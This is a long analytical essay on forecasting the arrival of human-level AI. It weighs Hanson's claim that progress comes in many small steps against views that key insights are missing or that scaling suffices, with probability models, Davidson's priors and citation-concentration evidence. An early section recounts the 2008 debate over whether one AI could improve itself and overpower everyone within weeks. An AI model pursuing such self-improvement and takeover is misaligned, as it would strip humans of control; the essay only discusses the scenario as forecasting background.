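# Small innovations, rare breakthroughs and the arrival date of human-level AI

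## The claim that AI advances by many small steps

Forecasts of when human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, will arrive differ by a century or more, partly because forecasters disagree about how technologies improve. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that AI, like most technologies, advances through many small improvements, and that human-level AI is therefore unlikely to arrive by surprise. Others expect a few large discoveries to decide the date. Still others think the important discoveries have already happened and that most of the remaining work is building bigger systems.

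Even if Hanson is right that AI advances by many small steps, human-level AI could be near or far off, because the date also depends on how many steps remain and how quickly researchers take them. Suppose human-level AI takes 1,000 improvements of equal size and researchers find 20 a year. If they already have 500, the wait is 25 years, and if they have 960, it is two. In both cases, anyone able to count the steps would see human-level AI approaching. 80,000 Hours, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, described AI as having become "a bit more useful every month for years now", and added that many experts in early 2026 had begun to predict an imminent explosion in machine intelligence.

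Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which total progress comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. Lumpiness is a matter of degree, and Issa Rice points out in the wiki entry *Lumpiness* that it is unclear how uneven a distribution must be before it counts as lumpy. Hanson grants that large steps happen occasionally, but he claims that they make up a small share of total progress.

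Lumpiness comes up in two arguments about AI that are easy to confuse. One concerns the arrival date, the year in which human-level AI first exists. The other concerns takeoff speed, how fast AI and its effects grow around and after that year. A person can expect a long wait followed by a quick change, as Hanson does. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his estimate that the next great economic transition will take roughly a decade, which is very fast compared with the Industrial Revolution.

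### From rival teams to dates

The argument began in a debate about takeoff. In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared a blog with him, debated whether a single AI could start out weak, improve itself, and overpower everybody else within weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later rounds. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early hypertext system, and who wanted to use each generation of tools to make the next. The team seemed as well placed as any to outpace the rest of the world by improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need not just a few key ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and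 users.

In the same weeks he listed the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", because competitors differ more when a product's quality depends more on a few crucial choices. So lumpiness was at first a reason to expect one team to leap ahead, and without it he would expect competitors to stay close together.

Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly disagreed about dates. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, although progress up to then gave no strong reason to expect it in the next few decades. This included brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which Hanson thought the likelier route. They disagreed about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put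 it below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson was still using the word this way in March 2018, when he wrote that a team finding "a big lump" might jump far ahead of its rivals (quoted by Rice). He applied the idea to dates most clearly in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Asked for his timeline, he stood by at least a century and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of the two interviewers, noted that this was much longer than the roughly 50 years AI researchers tended to give, and attributed much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk to his longer timeline.

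### Hanson's argument in steps

Hanson's starting point in the AI Impacts interview is that nearly everyone will accept a long average wait. What people worry about is an early surprise. If human-level AI came as one great lump, then an average wait of 200 years would mean a chance of one in 200 every year, next year included. Smaller steps narrow the spread around the average and so take probability away from the early years. Laid out as premises, with the kind of evidence that could support or sink each, the argument runs:

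1. Most of the value of innovation lies in many small steps. Citation counts, patent values and the performance records of older technologies bear on this.
2. AI is no exception. The relevant evidence is the performance record of AI systems, citations within computer science, experiments on AI training methods, and what biologists know about brains.
3. Much of the distance to human-level AI remains. Here there is little to go on except expert judgement.
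4. Therefore human-level AI is much less likely to arrive in the next few years than a constant yearly chance, with the same average date, would suggest.

Hanson supports the first premise with the research literature on innovation and with examples such as the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. He says that curve isn't perfectly smooth, but its biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. He adds that a large idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works well, so even a real breakthrough tends to reach the world gradually.

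The best support for the second premise comes from *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), which argues that progress in a narrow technology often comes in jumps, but the jumps average out over a wide one. "Mental tasks" is a wider category than energy or transport, so a discovery that was large relative to all mental tasks would be larger than any past breakthrough in those fields. But the jumps average out only if different tasks improve for different reasons. If a single training method improved writing, programming and image recognition together, the jump would not average out, however wide the category.

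Hanson's partial answer is that there is little such common machinery to find. He pictures a mind as a big kit of tools, most of them specialised, with most of its value in the specialised ones. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) he calls this a claim about lumpy innovation. He distinguishes it from the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many separate services, which he calls a claim about lumpy tasks, or how work divides up. The distinction matters for dates because a hundred firms might sell a hundred narrow AI services, and one discovery might improve all of them in the same month.

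The argument's long dates come from its premise about remaining distance, which is the least secure of the three. Hanson reasoned that if it took this many years to get halfway, nobody should expect the second half in the next five. He offered "halfway" as a supposition, then said that people could roughly guess they were "not almost there". He argued this because researchers with long and broad experience said so, practitioners' reports of their own progress pointed to a century or more, and earlier booms in AI had also produced demonstrations that dazzled people at the time. He considered AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, a large step but in line with earlier ones.

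A claim about how far away human-level AI is will go out of date, even though a claim about the pattern of innovation can hold for centuries. "Not almost there" could have been right in 2019 and wrong some years later without any change in the size of the steps. A reader who accepts the first two premises today therefore still has to ask again whether human-level AI is close.

The argument makes two further assumptions. The first is that progress keeps a steady pace, though Hanson himself says that past progress is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. The second is that many small insights produce many small gains in ability. Rice describes a case where they don't. Researchers accumulate insights for years while the AI barely improves, and then one more, no bigger than the others, acts like the missing gear in a machine and performance jumps. Outsiders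 can see human-level AI coming only if the AI's abilities also improve gradually.

### The view that a few key insights are missing

Many of Hanson's opponents reject the second premise because they think intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. Hanson states their case well in the AI Impacts interview: perhaps researchers have found only small lumps because they have not yet reached "the mother lode". If so, decades of modest improvements are weak evidence about what comes next, since none of them came from work on that core.

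After a debate in 2011, Hanson recorded some of Yudkowsky's reasons for believing in such a core, including that humans came to dominate chimpanzees and that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more recent version of the argument in *Foom and doom 1* (2025). He holds that the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a rather small genome to specify, and that humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it. He does not think that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will match those abilities. He thinks a different and much better kind of algorithm remains to be discovered.

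This leaves the date mostly unknown. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, compares our position to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard knew that such weapons were possible but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the next breakthrough in AI might take ten years or might come tomorrow. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's date for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Those shifts are good evidence that forecasters were badly wrong about something. They don't show that a large breakthrough was the cause, because people who underestimate the speed of steady progress will also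 have to move their forecasts earlier.

A missing insight can just as well mean a long wait. One reader replied to Byrnes that anyone who gives up on language models has no strong reason to expect something much better within five or ten years, given how long neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm. Another answered that compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, has only recently become cheap enough for a serious search. By his rough figures, a training run matching the number of operations a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. He still thought that, leaving language models aside, such considerations should not raise anyone's estimate much above a 25% chance within ten years.

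Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates a shorter wait from the dates of past landmarks. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, and the transformer, the design underlying language models, is about nine. Using the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has, he gives a one-in-four chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five. The result depends heavily on which landmarks he chose to count. But it does answer people who assume that needing a new paradigm means a long wait.

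Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives near dates for human-level AI even though he thinks discoveries are still missing. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" and gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within the decade. He defines this as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is close to human-level AI as defined above. He later told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path, which suggests he may have seen less need for a breakthrough. By October he expected artificial general intelligence in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.

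Someone can believe that a big idea is missing and still expect human-level AI to arrive gradually. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that researchers would first get a weak version of any new method working and would probably combine it with language models, so its benefits would add to existing trends over years.

### The view that known methods are enough

The remaining view is that language models and their close relatives will reach human level with more compute and ordinary refinement. Byrnes, who rejects this view, guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance support it. At least one of these researchers replied that his own opinions did not depend much on it. Alexander says the forecasting rule that goes with this view is to extrapolate from the current scaling of language models.

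This camp and Hanson largely agree that the steps are small, and neither expects a single great discovery. They disagree about how far the field has to go and how fast it is moving, and an argument Hanson made in 2011 weakens the case for his own dates. One of his reasons for thinking that powerful new insights are rare was that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to run old methods more vigorously. If so, calendar years are a poor measure of progress. A decade in which developers multiply their compute many times over may bring more progress than the several decades before it, so the time it took to get halfway is no guide to how long the second half will take.

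The risk for this camp is that some necessary ability fails to improve however much compute developers add. Alexander expects that the leading companies would then spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, find one that works, and resume scaling. This assumes that a workable alternative already exists; if none does, the arrival date of human-level AI depends on someone discovering one.

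## How the size of steps affects the arrival date

The simplest case to calculate, from Hanson's 2019 interview with AI Impacts, is a single discovery with an average wait of 200 years. If the discovery has not come yet, the chance that it comes in the next year (the hazard rate) is 0.5%, however long people have already waited. The chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−t/200), which is 4.9% for ten years and 22% for 50. It has a 50% chance of arriving in the first 139 years, but the average wait is longer because the discovery could take many centuries.

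Hanson accepted that half a percent a year would be a reason to start preparing. He then described the opposite extreme, where progress comes in small pieces and human-level AI takes "10% less or 10% more" than the average time. Simple probability theory connects the two extremes and shows how many steps his 10% requires.

### Equal steps in sequence

If human-level AI instead requires four discoveries, each with an average wait of 50 years, and work on each can begin only when the one before it is complete, the average total is still 200 years. But for human-level AI to arrive within 50 years, researchers must make all four discoveries in the time that one takes on average. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x is the average number of discoveries they would make in the time allowed. Here x is 1, and the chance is about 1.9%. The chance of arrival within ten years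 falls even more sharply, from about one in 20 to about one in 18,000.

| Equal steps | Average wait for each | Standard deviation of the date | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 200 years | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 100 years | 141 years | 9% | 26% |
| 4 | 50 years | 100 years | 1.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 20 years | 63 years | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100 | 2 years | 20 years | practically zero | practically zero |

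The standard deviation measures how far the date typically falls from its average. For one discovery with a constant hazard rate, it equals the average wait. When waits are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. So n steps averaging 200/n years each have a total variance of n × (200/n)², and the standard deviation of the date is 200/√n. With 100 steps that is 20 years, and human-level AI arrives after 180 to 220 years about two times in three. Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" therefore corresponds to about 100 equal steps, and a 5% spread would require 400.

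Small steps shift probability from the early years to later ones. They make an early surprise unlikely only while many of them remain. In the four-step case, once researchers have made three of the discoveries, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is about 2%, four times what it would be with a single breakthrough.

The same arithmetic helps explain why people can forecast some large projects fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, from insight. Video games take much creative work, but their announced release dates, though often too optimistic, are seldom wildly wrong. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a grind forecast for AI only if the forecaster first made a good case that AI needs no new insight,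 and they found that forecasts based on computer speed often lack this argument.

Steps can also happen in parallel. Suppose researchers work on 100 equally hard problems at once, and human-level AI arrives when they solve the last. If the average is again 200 years, the standard deviation is about 49 years rather than 20, because the date now depends on whichever problem takes longest. An early arrival is still very unlikely. Even with only four problems and the same average, the chance of arrival within 50 years is 2.7%.

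Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If any one of five independent discoveries would be enough, and each has an average wait of 200 years, the average wait for the first is 40 years. Armstrong and Sotala mention this possibility, but say that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it.

### Steps of different sizes

Real discoveries differ greatly in size. Suppose researchers make them at a steady average rate, and each discovery covers a random amount of the remaining distance to human-level AI. A common model for such sizes is the lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. The variance of those logarithms, here called s, measures how unequal the discoveries are in size.

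With n equal steps, the relative variance of the date (its variance divided by the square of its average) is 1/n. Unequal steps multiply this by the average squared size divided by the square of the average size. If the sizes are lognormal and their logarithms have variance s, that factor is e^s, so the relative variance is about e^s/n.

Citation counts suggest a value of about 1.3 for s, and e^1.3 is about 3.7. A hundred such steps therefore spread the date as widely as about 27 equal ones, and the standard deviation rises from 20 years to 38. The steps are quite unequal, with the largest tenth covering about 44% of the distance and the largest hundredth about 12%. Such a field would have some famous breakthroughs and a lot of minor work, but the date would still be fairly predictable. Only much greater inequality would undo the effect of having many steps. At s = 3, a hundred steps spread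 the date as widely as about five equal ones. At s = 4.6, they spread it as widely as about one, although the formula is only a rough guide by then.

The arrival date can be even less certain if step sizes follow a power law, in which the share of steps above size x falls as x to a fixed negative power. The size of that power is called the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means more very large steps. Below an exponent of 2, the average squared size is infinite, so the formula no longer works. More steps still narrow the spread of arrival dates as long as the exponent is above 1, but slowly. Halving the spread takes four times as many steps when they are equal or lognormal, eight times as many with an exponent of 1.5, and 64 times as many with an exponent of 1.2. At 1 or below, the largest step tends to rival all the others combined, and adding steps hardly narrows the spread.

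Human-level AI could arrive early if one enormous discovery covers most of the distance. Suppose researchers make one discovery every two years on average and have a hundred average-sized steps to go. The chance of finishing within 50 years is well below 0.1% if step sizes are lognormal with s = 1.3, and a little under 1% if they follow a power law with exponent 1.5. The heavy tail therefore makes an early arrival many times more likely, but the chance is still far below the 22% for a single breakthrough.

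Heavy tails also make the past a poor guide. With an exponent of 1.5, only about one discovery in 3,400 would cover three-quarters of that distance, so a record of a few dozen or a few hundred discoveries would probably contain none that large. Data on the value of patents and inventions can help determine whether innovation has tails this heavy.

### Distance and pace

Small steps make the arrival date more predictable, whether it is near or far. If researchers have completed 90 of 100 steps and complete five a year, human-level AI is two years away on average, with a standard deviation of about eight months.

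Hanson's "halfway" argument works the same way. When he gave the interview, 63 years had passed since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting point for AI as a field. If researchers had taken 50 of 100 equal steps by then, the other 50 would take about 63 more years at the same pace, give or take nine. The chance of finishing within five years would be practically zero, compared with 2.5% if the chance were a constant one in 200 a year. The argument is strong if "halfway" is right, but if researchers had already taken 95 of the steps, the last five would take a little over three years by the same calculation.

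A forecasting model from the Median Group, a research organisation, makes this dependence explicit. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* explains that the model assumes AI advances by accumulating insights, which it separates from gains that come from more computing power. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

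The pace can also change. Let W be the remaining work, measured in years at today's pace, and let research effort grow at a continuous rate g. The work then takes ln(1 + gW)/g years. If 200 years of work remain and effort grows by 10% a year, it takes ln(21)/0.1, or about 30 years. At 5% growth it takes 48 years, and at 20% it takes 19. Growth also reduces the effect of errors in estimating the remaining work. With 10% growth, 100 years of work takes 24 years and 400 years of work takes 37, so people whose estimates of the work differ by a factor of four would disagree about the date by only 13 years.

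Growth of 10% a year is a plausible assumption. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 11% a year as its central figure for growth in AI research labour. But Davidson preferred a model in which each 1% increase in all the research done so far has the same chance of success, rather than each extra year of a researcher's time. He preferred it because it fits a common economic model of research, in which progress becomes harder as technology advances. If so, exponential growth in effort only keeps progress steady and does not shorten the 200 years.

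The same growth in effort could mean a wait of 30 years or 200, depending on how much harder the later steps are. The wait also depends on how long the growth lasts. Davidson points out that the number of AI researchers cannot keep growing by 11% a year indefinitely. If 10% growth stopped after 15 years and effort then stayed level, the 30-year wait would become 52 years.

Automated research, however, could bring the date forward. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one line of forecasts, going back to Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, estimates the distance to human-level AI by comparing computers with the human brain. Later models in that line also include AI research done by AI systems. In those models, partial success speeds up the remaining work, so human-level AI can arrive sooner than growth in the number of human researchers would suggest.

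### When nobody knows the distance

All the narrow date ranges above assume that forecasters know roughly how much work remains. Hanson conceded in the interview that without this knowledge the date stays "relatively random", even if progress is no lumpier than in the past.

Suppose every step is tiny and researchers complete exactly five a year, but the number remaining could be anything from zero to 2,000, with every number equally likely. The average wait is 200 years, as in the single-breakthrough example. The chance of arrival is 2.5% within ten years and 12.5% within 50, each more than half the corresponding chance in that example. If forecasters knew that 1,000 steps remained, both chances would be zero. The only uncertainty here is about how much work remains, and dividing that work into smaller steps would not reduce it.

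Greater uncertainty about how long the remaining work will take can make an early arrival more likely than it is in the single-breakthrough model. Suppose someone thinks the work is equally likely to take between one and ten years, between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time. The average wait is then about 145 years, but the chance of arrival within ten years is one in three. With the same average wait, the single-breakthrough model gives a chance of about 7%.

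This is a serious problem for anyone who infers directly from small steps that human-level AI is unlikely soon. Hanson's conclusion follows only if he can rule out the short distances, as he thought he could in 2019, and the size of the steps does not help him do that. Small steps can help later, if AI systems visibly improve with each one, because forecasters can then see the distance shrink and correct their estimates.

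### Thresholds

Sometimes steps accumulate without any visible improvement. Between 1939 and July 1945, physicists and engineers solved many problems to build the atomic bomb, but none of the solutions by itself produced even a small nuclear explosion. Then the first test released as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. A chart of explosive yield would have stayed at zero for six years and then jumped, although the last piece of work was no larger than many of the earlier ones. The bomb is an example of Rice's missing-gear case from *Lumpiness*.

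If progress has no visible effect until it crosses a threshold, people get less warning of human-level AI, but the arrival date doesn't change. If human-level AI takes 100 equal steps with an average total of 200 years, the standard deviation is 20 years whether each step improves AI a little or the first 99 do nothing useful. But after 90 steps, people in the first case can see very capable machines, while people in the second see no sign that human-level AI is close, so their forecasts have to stay as uncertain as those of someone who doesn't know how many steps remain.

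Insiders may get more warning than outsiders if they know what the finished system needs. The leaders of the Manhattan Project could track deliveries of uranium and plutonium, while almost everyone else learned of the bomb when the United States used it. AI researchers have no agreed list of parts, so in a pure threshold case even they might get little warning.

### Davidson's forecast from minimal information

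In his 2021 report, Davidson tries to forecast when human-level AI will arrive without estimating how much progress is still needed. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence. This is human-level AI with a price limit, since he defines it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

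He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events with a constant but unknown chance. He treats each year as a trial and assumes that, before the first trial, every chance of success from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After N failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). After 64 years of failure, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the period up to 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the chance would have been 91% within the first ten years.

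Davidson therefore lowered the chance on the first trial to about one in 300. He chose this number by judgement, after looking at how often ambitious research fields reach their goals, how often technologies transform work, and how long mathematicians take to settle notable conjectures. In the simplest version of his model, the yearly chance of success after n failures is 1/(300 + n). By 2020 this chance had fallen only to one in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 was about 4%.

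The model gives little support to the argument that AI researchers have failed for so long that success must be far off. If the chance of success on the first trial was one in 300, 64 failures are unsurprising and should hardly change anyone's mind. Davidson found that estimates of about a 1% chance of human-level AI by 2036 came mainly from assuming a very low chance on the first trial, so people who hold them must have thought AI extremely hard before anyone had tried.

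He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in either total research labour so far or the compute used for the largest AI system, instead of as a period of calendar time. Because both were growing fast, the chance by 2036 rose to 8% with research labour and 15% with compute. After combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that such AI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

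Davidson's model of multiple steps is the most direct test of Hanson's reasoning. It treated artificial general intelligence as a set of separate achievements, all of them necessary, and adjusted their difficulty so that the chance of success in the first 100 years of research stayed the same. As expected, the extra requirements made success less likely in the early decades, but those decades had already passed, so the chance of success from 2020 to 2036 rose. It was 4.2% with one requirement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Requiring the steps to come in order gave similar results.

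More steps made arrival by 2036 slightly more likely because the model makes no assumption about how many steps researchers have already completed. Davidson notes that, under the sequential model, only one step may remain. To get Hanson's result, one would have to add the assumption that many steps remain, or assume from the start that the whole task would probably take many centuries. Davidson thinks the second assumption deserves some weight but that it would be unreasonable to be confident in it.

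Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. Davidson thinks this rule, an application of Laplace's, tends to give waits that are too short. For example, a person who sees a month-old building should not expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer. The rule works better when something has already lasted far longer than anyone expected.

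The weakness of Davidson's model is that it ignores how close AI systems are to general intelligence. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that this made its near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then still far from that goal. The same omission can make them too low. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built artificial general intelligence by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should drop from 8% to 4.6%. The model counts those years as failed trials, even though AI systems improved enormously during them. Davidson says that when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come, as with the number of transistors on a chip, it is better to extrapolate the rate of progress.

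### Multiplying the required steps

Another way to forecast is to fix a deadline, list everything that has to happen before it, estimate the chance of each item and multiply the chances together. This tends to give very low probabilities. Six independent requirements with a 50% chance each have a joint chance of 1.6%.

The requirements are rarely independent. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be fairly easy, giving each requirement a 90% chance of success, or hard, giving each a 10% chance. Each requirement still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance of meeting all six is now about 27%, because success with one is evidence that the others are easy too. Davidson's models with several requirements also assume independence, and he calls the assumption fairly unrealistic for that reason.

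A forecaster can deal with this by estimating each chance assuming that all the earlier requirements have been met. In the example, the sixth estimate should then be about 90%, which makes the product correct. This is hard to do well because the forecaster must imagine a world where AI research has already gone much better than expected and judge everything else from there.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, criticized a forecast of this kind. He said he did not understand what its 70% figure for avoiding disruption by war was a probability of, or why anyone was multiplying the numbers. His larger disagreement was about AI systems that do research, which he expected to bring the date much closer. Such systems would make progress on the remaining requirements correlated, since they would help with many of them at once.

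Multiplying the steps' probabilities can give the wrong answer even when the steps are independent, if the forecaster gives each one its own deadline. For example, each of the four steps averaging 50 years has a 63% chance of finishing within 50 years. Multiplying those four chances gives a 16% chance that human-level AI arrives within 200 years. The true chance is 57%, because a step that takes 20 years leaves 30 extra years for the others.

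## Evidence from citation counts

In 2017 AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go and still played better than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI advances in large steps, and asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson replied that one large gain should hardly change anyone's view of the usual size of gains, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how common big earthquakes are. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test that people could run immediately. Bigger advances attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few AI papers should hold an unusually large share of the field's citations.

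Hanson predicted that citations in recent machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, would not be much more concentrated than in most other fields. He thought there was already enough data to test even the narrower view that only machine learning had become lumpy, and only in the previous five years.

### One curve for many fields

The test compares the concentration of citations in AI with a normal level, which Hanson took from *Science of science*, a review in the journal *Science* by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018). According to the passage he quotes, citations follow the same curve in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. The finding goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008). Radicchi and Fortunato also worked on the review, so the two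 papers are not independent support.

Radicchi and colleagues studied about 52,000 papers published in 1999 in 14 subject categories, from agricultural economics to nuclear physics, and added papers from 1990 and 2004 for three of the categories. They left out papers that nobody had cited. To compare fields, they divided each paper's citations by its field's average. An aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations has 3.5 times its field's average, while a developmental biology paper with 100 has 2.6 times. After this adjustment, the citation distributions for all the fields nearly coincided, and a lognormal distribution with a log-variance (the s of the previous section) of 1.3 fitted them well. Separate fits for each field gave values from 1.0 for microbiology to 1.8 for anesthesiology. The only computer science category was cybernetics, with 704 papers and a log-variance of 1.3.

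In a lognormal distribution, the log-variance s determines how concentrated the citations are. The top fraction p of papers holds a share Φ(√s − z) of all citations, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction p of the bell curve lies. For the top 10%, z is 1.28, and with s = 1.3 the share is Φ(1.14 − 1.28), or 44%. The table also gives the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when all papers have equally many citations and close to 1 when one paper has nearly all of them.

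| Log-variance | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of bottom half | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9% | 39% | 16% | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 12% | 44% | 13% | 0.58 |
| 1.8 | 16% | 52% | 9% | 0.66 |
| 2.6 | 24% | 63% | 5% | 0.75 |

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that citations are "not that lumpy" and that the few most-cited papers hold "a relatively small fraction" of the total. The second claim is fair if "few" means the top 1% of papers, which received 12% of citations, but wrong if it means the top 10%, which received nearly half. It is fairest for single papers, since the most-cited of the 704 cybernetics papers had 100 citations, about 2% of the field's total.

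His broader claim, that most of the value lies in many small innovations, also depends on what counts as small. On this curve, the 72% of papers with fewer citations than average hold only 28% of the total. But there are many above-average papers and no handful of them dominates, which is enough to keep the arrival date fairly predictable.

### Do all fields share the curve?

In the interview Hanson called the lumpiness of citations "field independent". Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked this on about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields, counting ten years of citations and including uncited papers. Across all fields combined, a paper needed 2.36 times its field's average number of citations to be in the top 10%. If all fields shared one curve, about 10% of the papers in each should pass that mark. The share was below 9%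 or above 11% in 55 fields, while chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood.

The deviations weren't noise, because mostly the same fields deviated among papers from 1994. But leaving out uncited papers removed many of the deviations. Only 23 of 176 fields then fell outside the range, against about 14 expected by chance. Waltman and colleagues suggest that some fields may really have a few very influential papers and many minor ones, while others have a more even spread, which would be a real difference in lumpiness.

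However, their check is a poor way to look for such a difference, because a field could be far lumpier than its neighbours and still pass. In a lognormal distribution, doubling the log-variance from 1.3 to 2.6 only lowers the share of papers with more than 2.36 times the average citations from 9.3% to 9.0%, but it doubles the share of citations held by the top 1% of papers from 12% to 24%.

*The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates* (Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to what Hanson needs because it measures shares of citations. It counts five years of citations for each of 3.7 million articles from 1998 to 2002. The top 9–10% of articles held about 44% of all citations, almost exactly what the 2008 curve implies, and the figures were very similar across sub-fields. *Individual and field citation distributions in 29 broad scientific fields* (Ruiz-Castillo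 and Costas, 2018) also found very similar skewness across fields, using 15 million articles. But a later version of the first paper (Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues, 2011) adds that the similarity partly breaks down within the upper and lower tails, and breakthroughs would be in the upper tail.

A power law with a tail exponent below 2 would make the arrival date much less predictable. Older studies of citations found exponents between about 1.5 and 2, according to Traag's (2022) review, *Citation models and research evaluation*. Those studies pooled papers from many fields, and some pooled different years. Traag thinks this pooling probably produced the heavy tails, and that citations in a single field and year are roughly lognormal. However, Eom and Fortunato (2011), in *Characterizing and Modeling Citation Dynamics*, found that a shifted power law fitted citations in physics journals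 better than a lognormal. Albarrán and colleagues could not rule out a power law in 140 of 219 sub-fields, but it covered only about 2% of articles, which received 13.5% of citations. In most cases the tail exponent was above 2.5, which makes the tail too thin to overturn Hanson's argument.

The result least favourable to him comes from two of the scientists who proposed the shared curve. In *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, Radicchi and Castellano (2012) studied 2.9 million papers in 172 categories. For each field, they worked out what adjustment would make its curve match that of all fields together. They no longer assumed that dividing by the average would be enough, and they nearly always had to raise citation counts to some power as well. If the curves are roughly lognormal, the exponent they report for a field is the standard deviation of its log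 citation counts divided by that of the pool. Most fields had exponents near 0.85. Software engineering had 1.19 for papers from 1999, and between 1.04 and 1.32 in the other years they studied. Squaring the ratio of 1.19 to 0.85 gives software engineering a log-variance about twice that of a typical field.

Radicchi and Castellano still call citation distributions universal, but by then they meant that all the curves belong to one family. Curves in that family can differ in width, which is what Hanson's test compares. They also found that the lognormal is only an approximation. Among papers from 2004, just 4% of categories had citations statistically consistent with it. With thousands of papers per category, even small departures from the lognormal are detectable, so this result matters less than the differences in width.

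### Citations in computer science and AI

Nobody appears to have published the test Hanson proposed. The test would have to compare machine learning with other fields over the same number of years, treat uncited papers the same way in every field, and include papers from before and after the deep learning boom. Several recent studies measure how concentrated citations are in computer science or AI, but each differs from the 2008 study in ways that affect the answer.

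*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, covering 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. Lu and colleagues measured how unequally each year's citations were spread over papers. The Gini coefficient was flat at about 0.60 until 2017, the year the transformer appeared, then rose to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. If citations are lognormally distributed, their log-variance rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. This study is the best evidence against Hanson's prediction because it compares a field with its own past using one method. But Lu and colleagues have little citation data from before 2012, and they don't say whether citations in other sciences became more concentrated in the same years.

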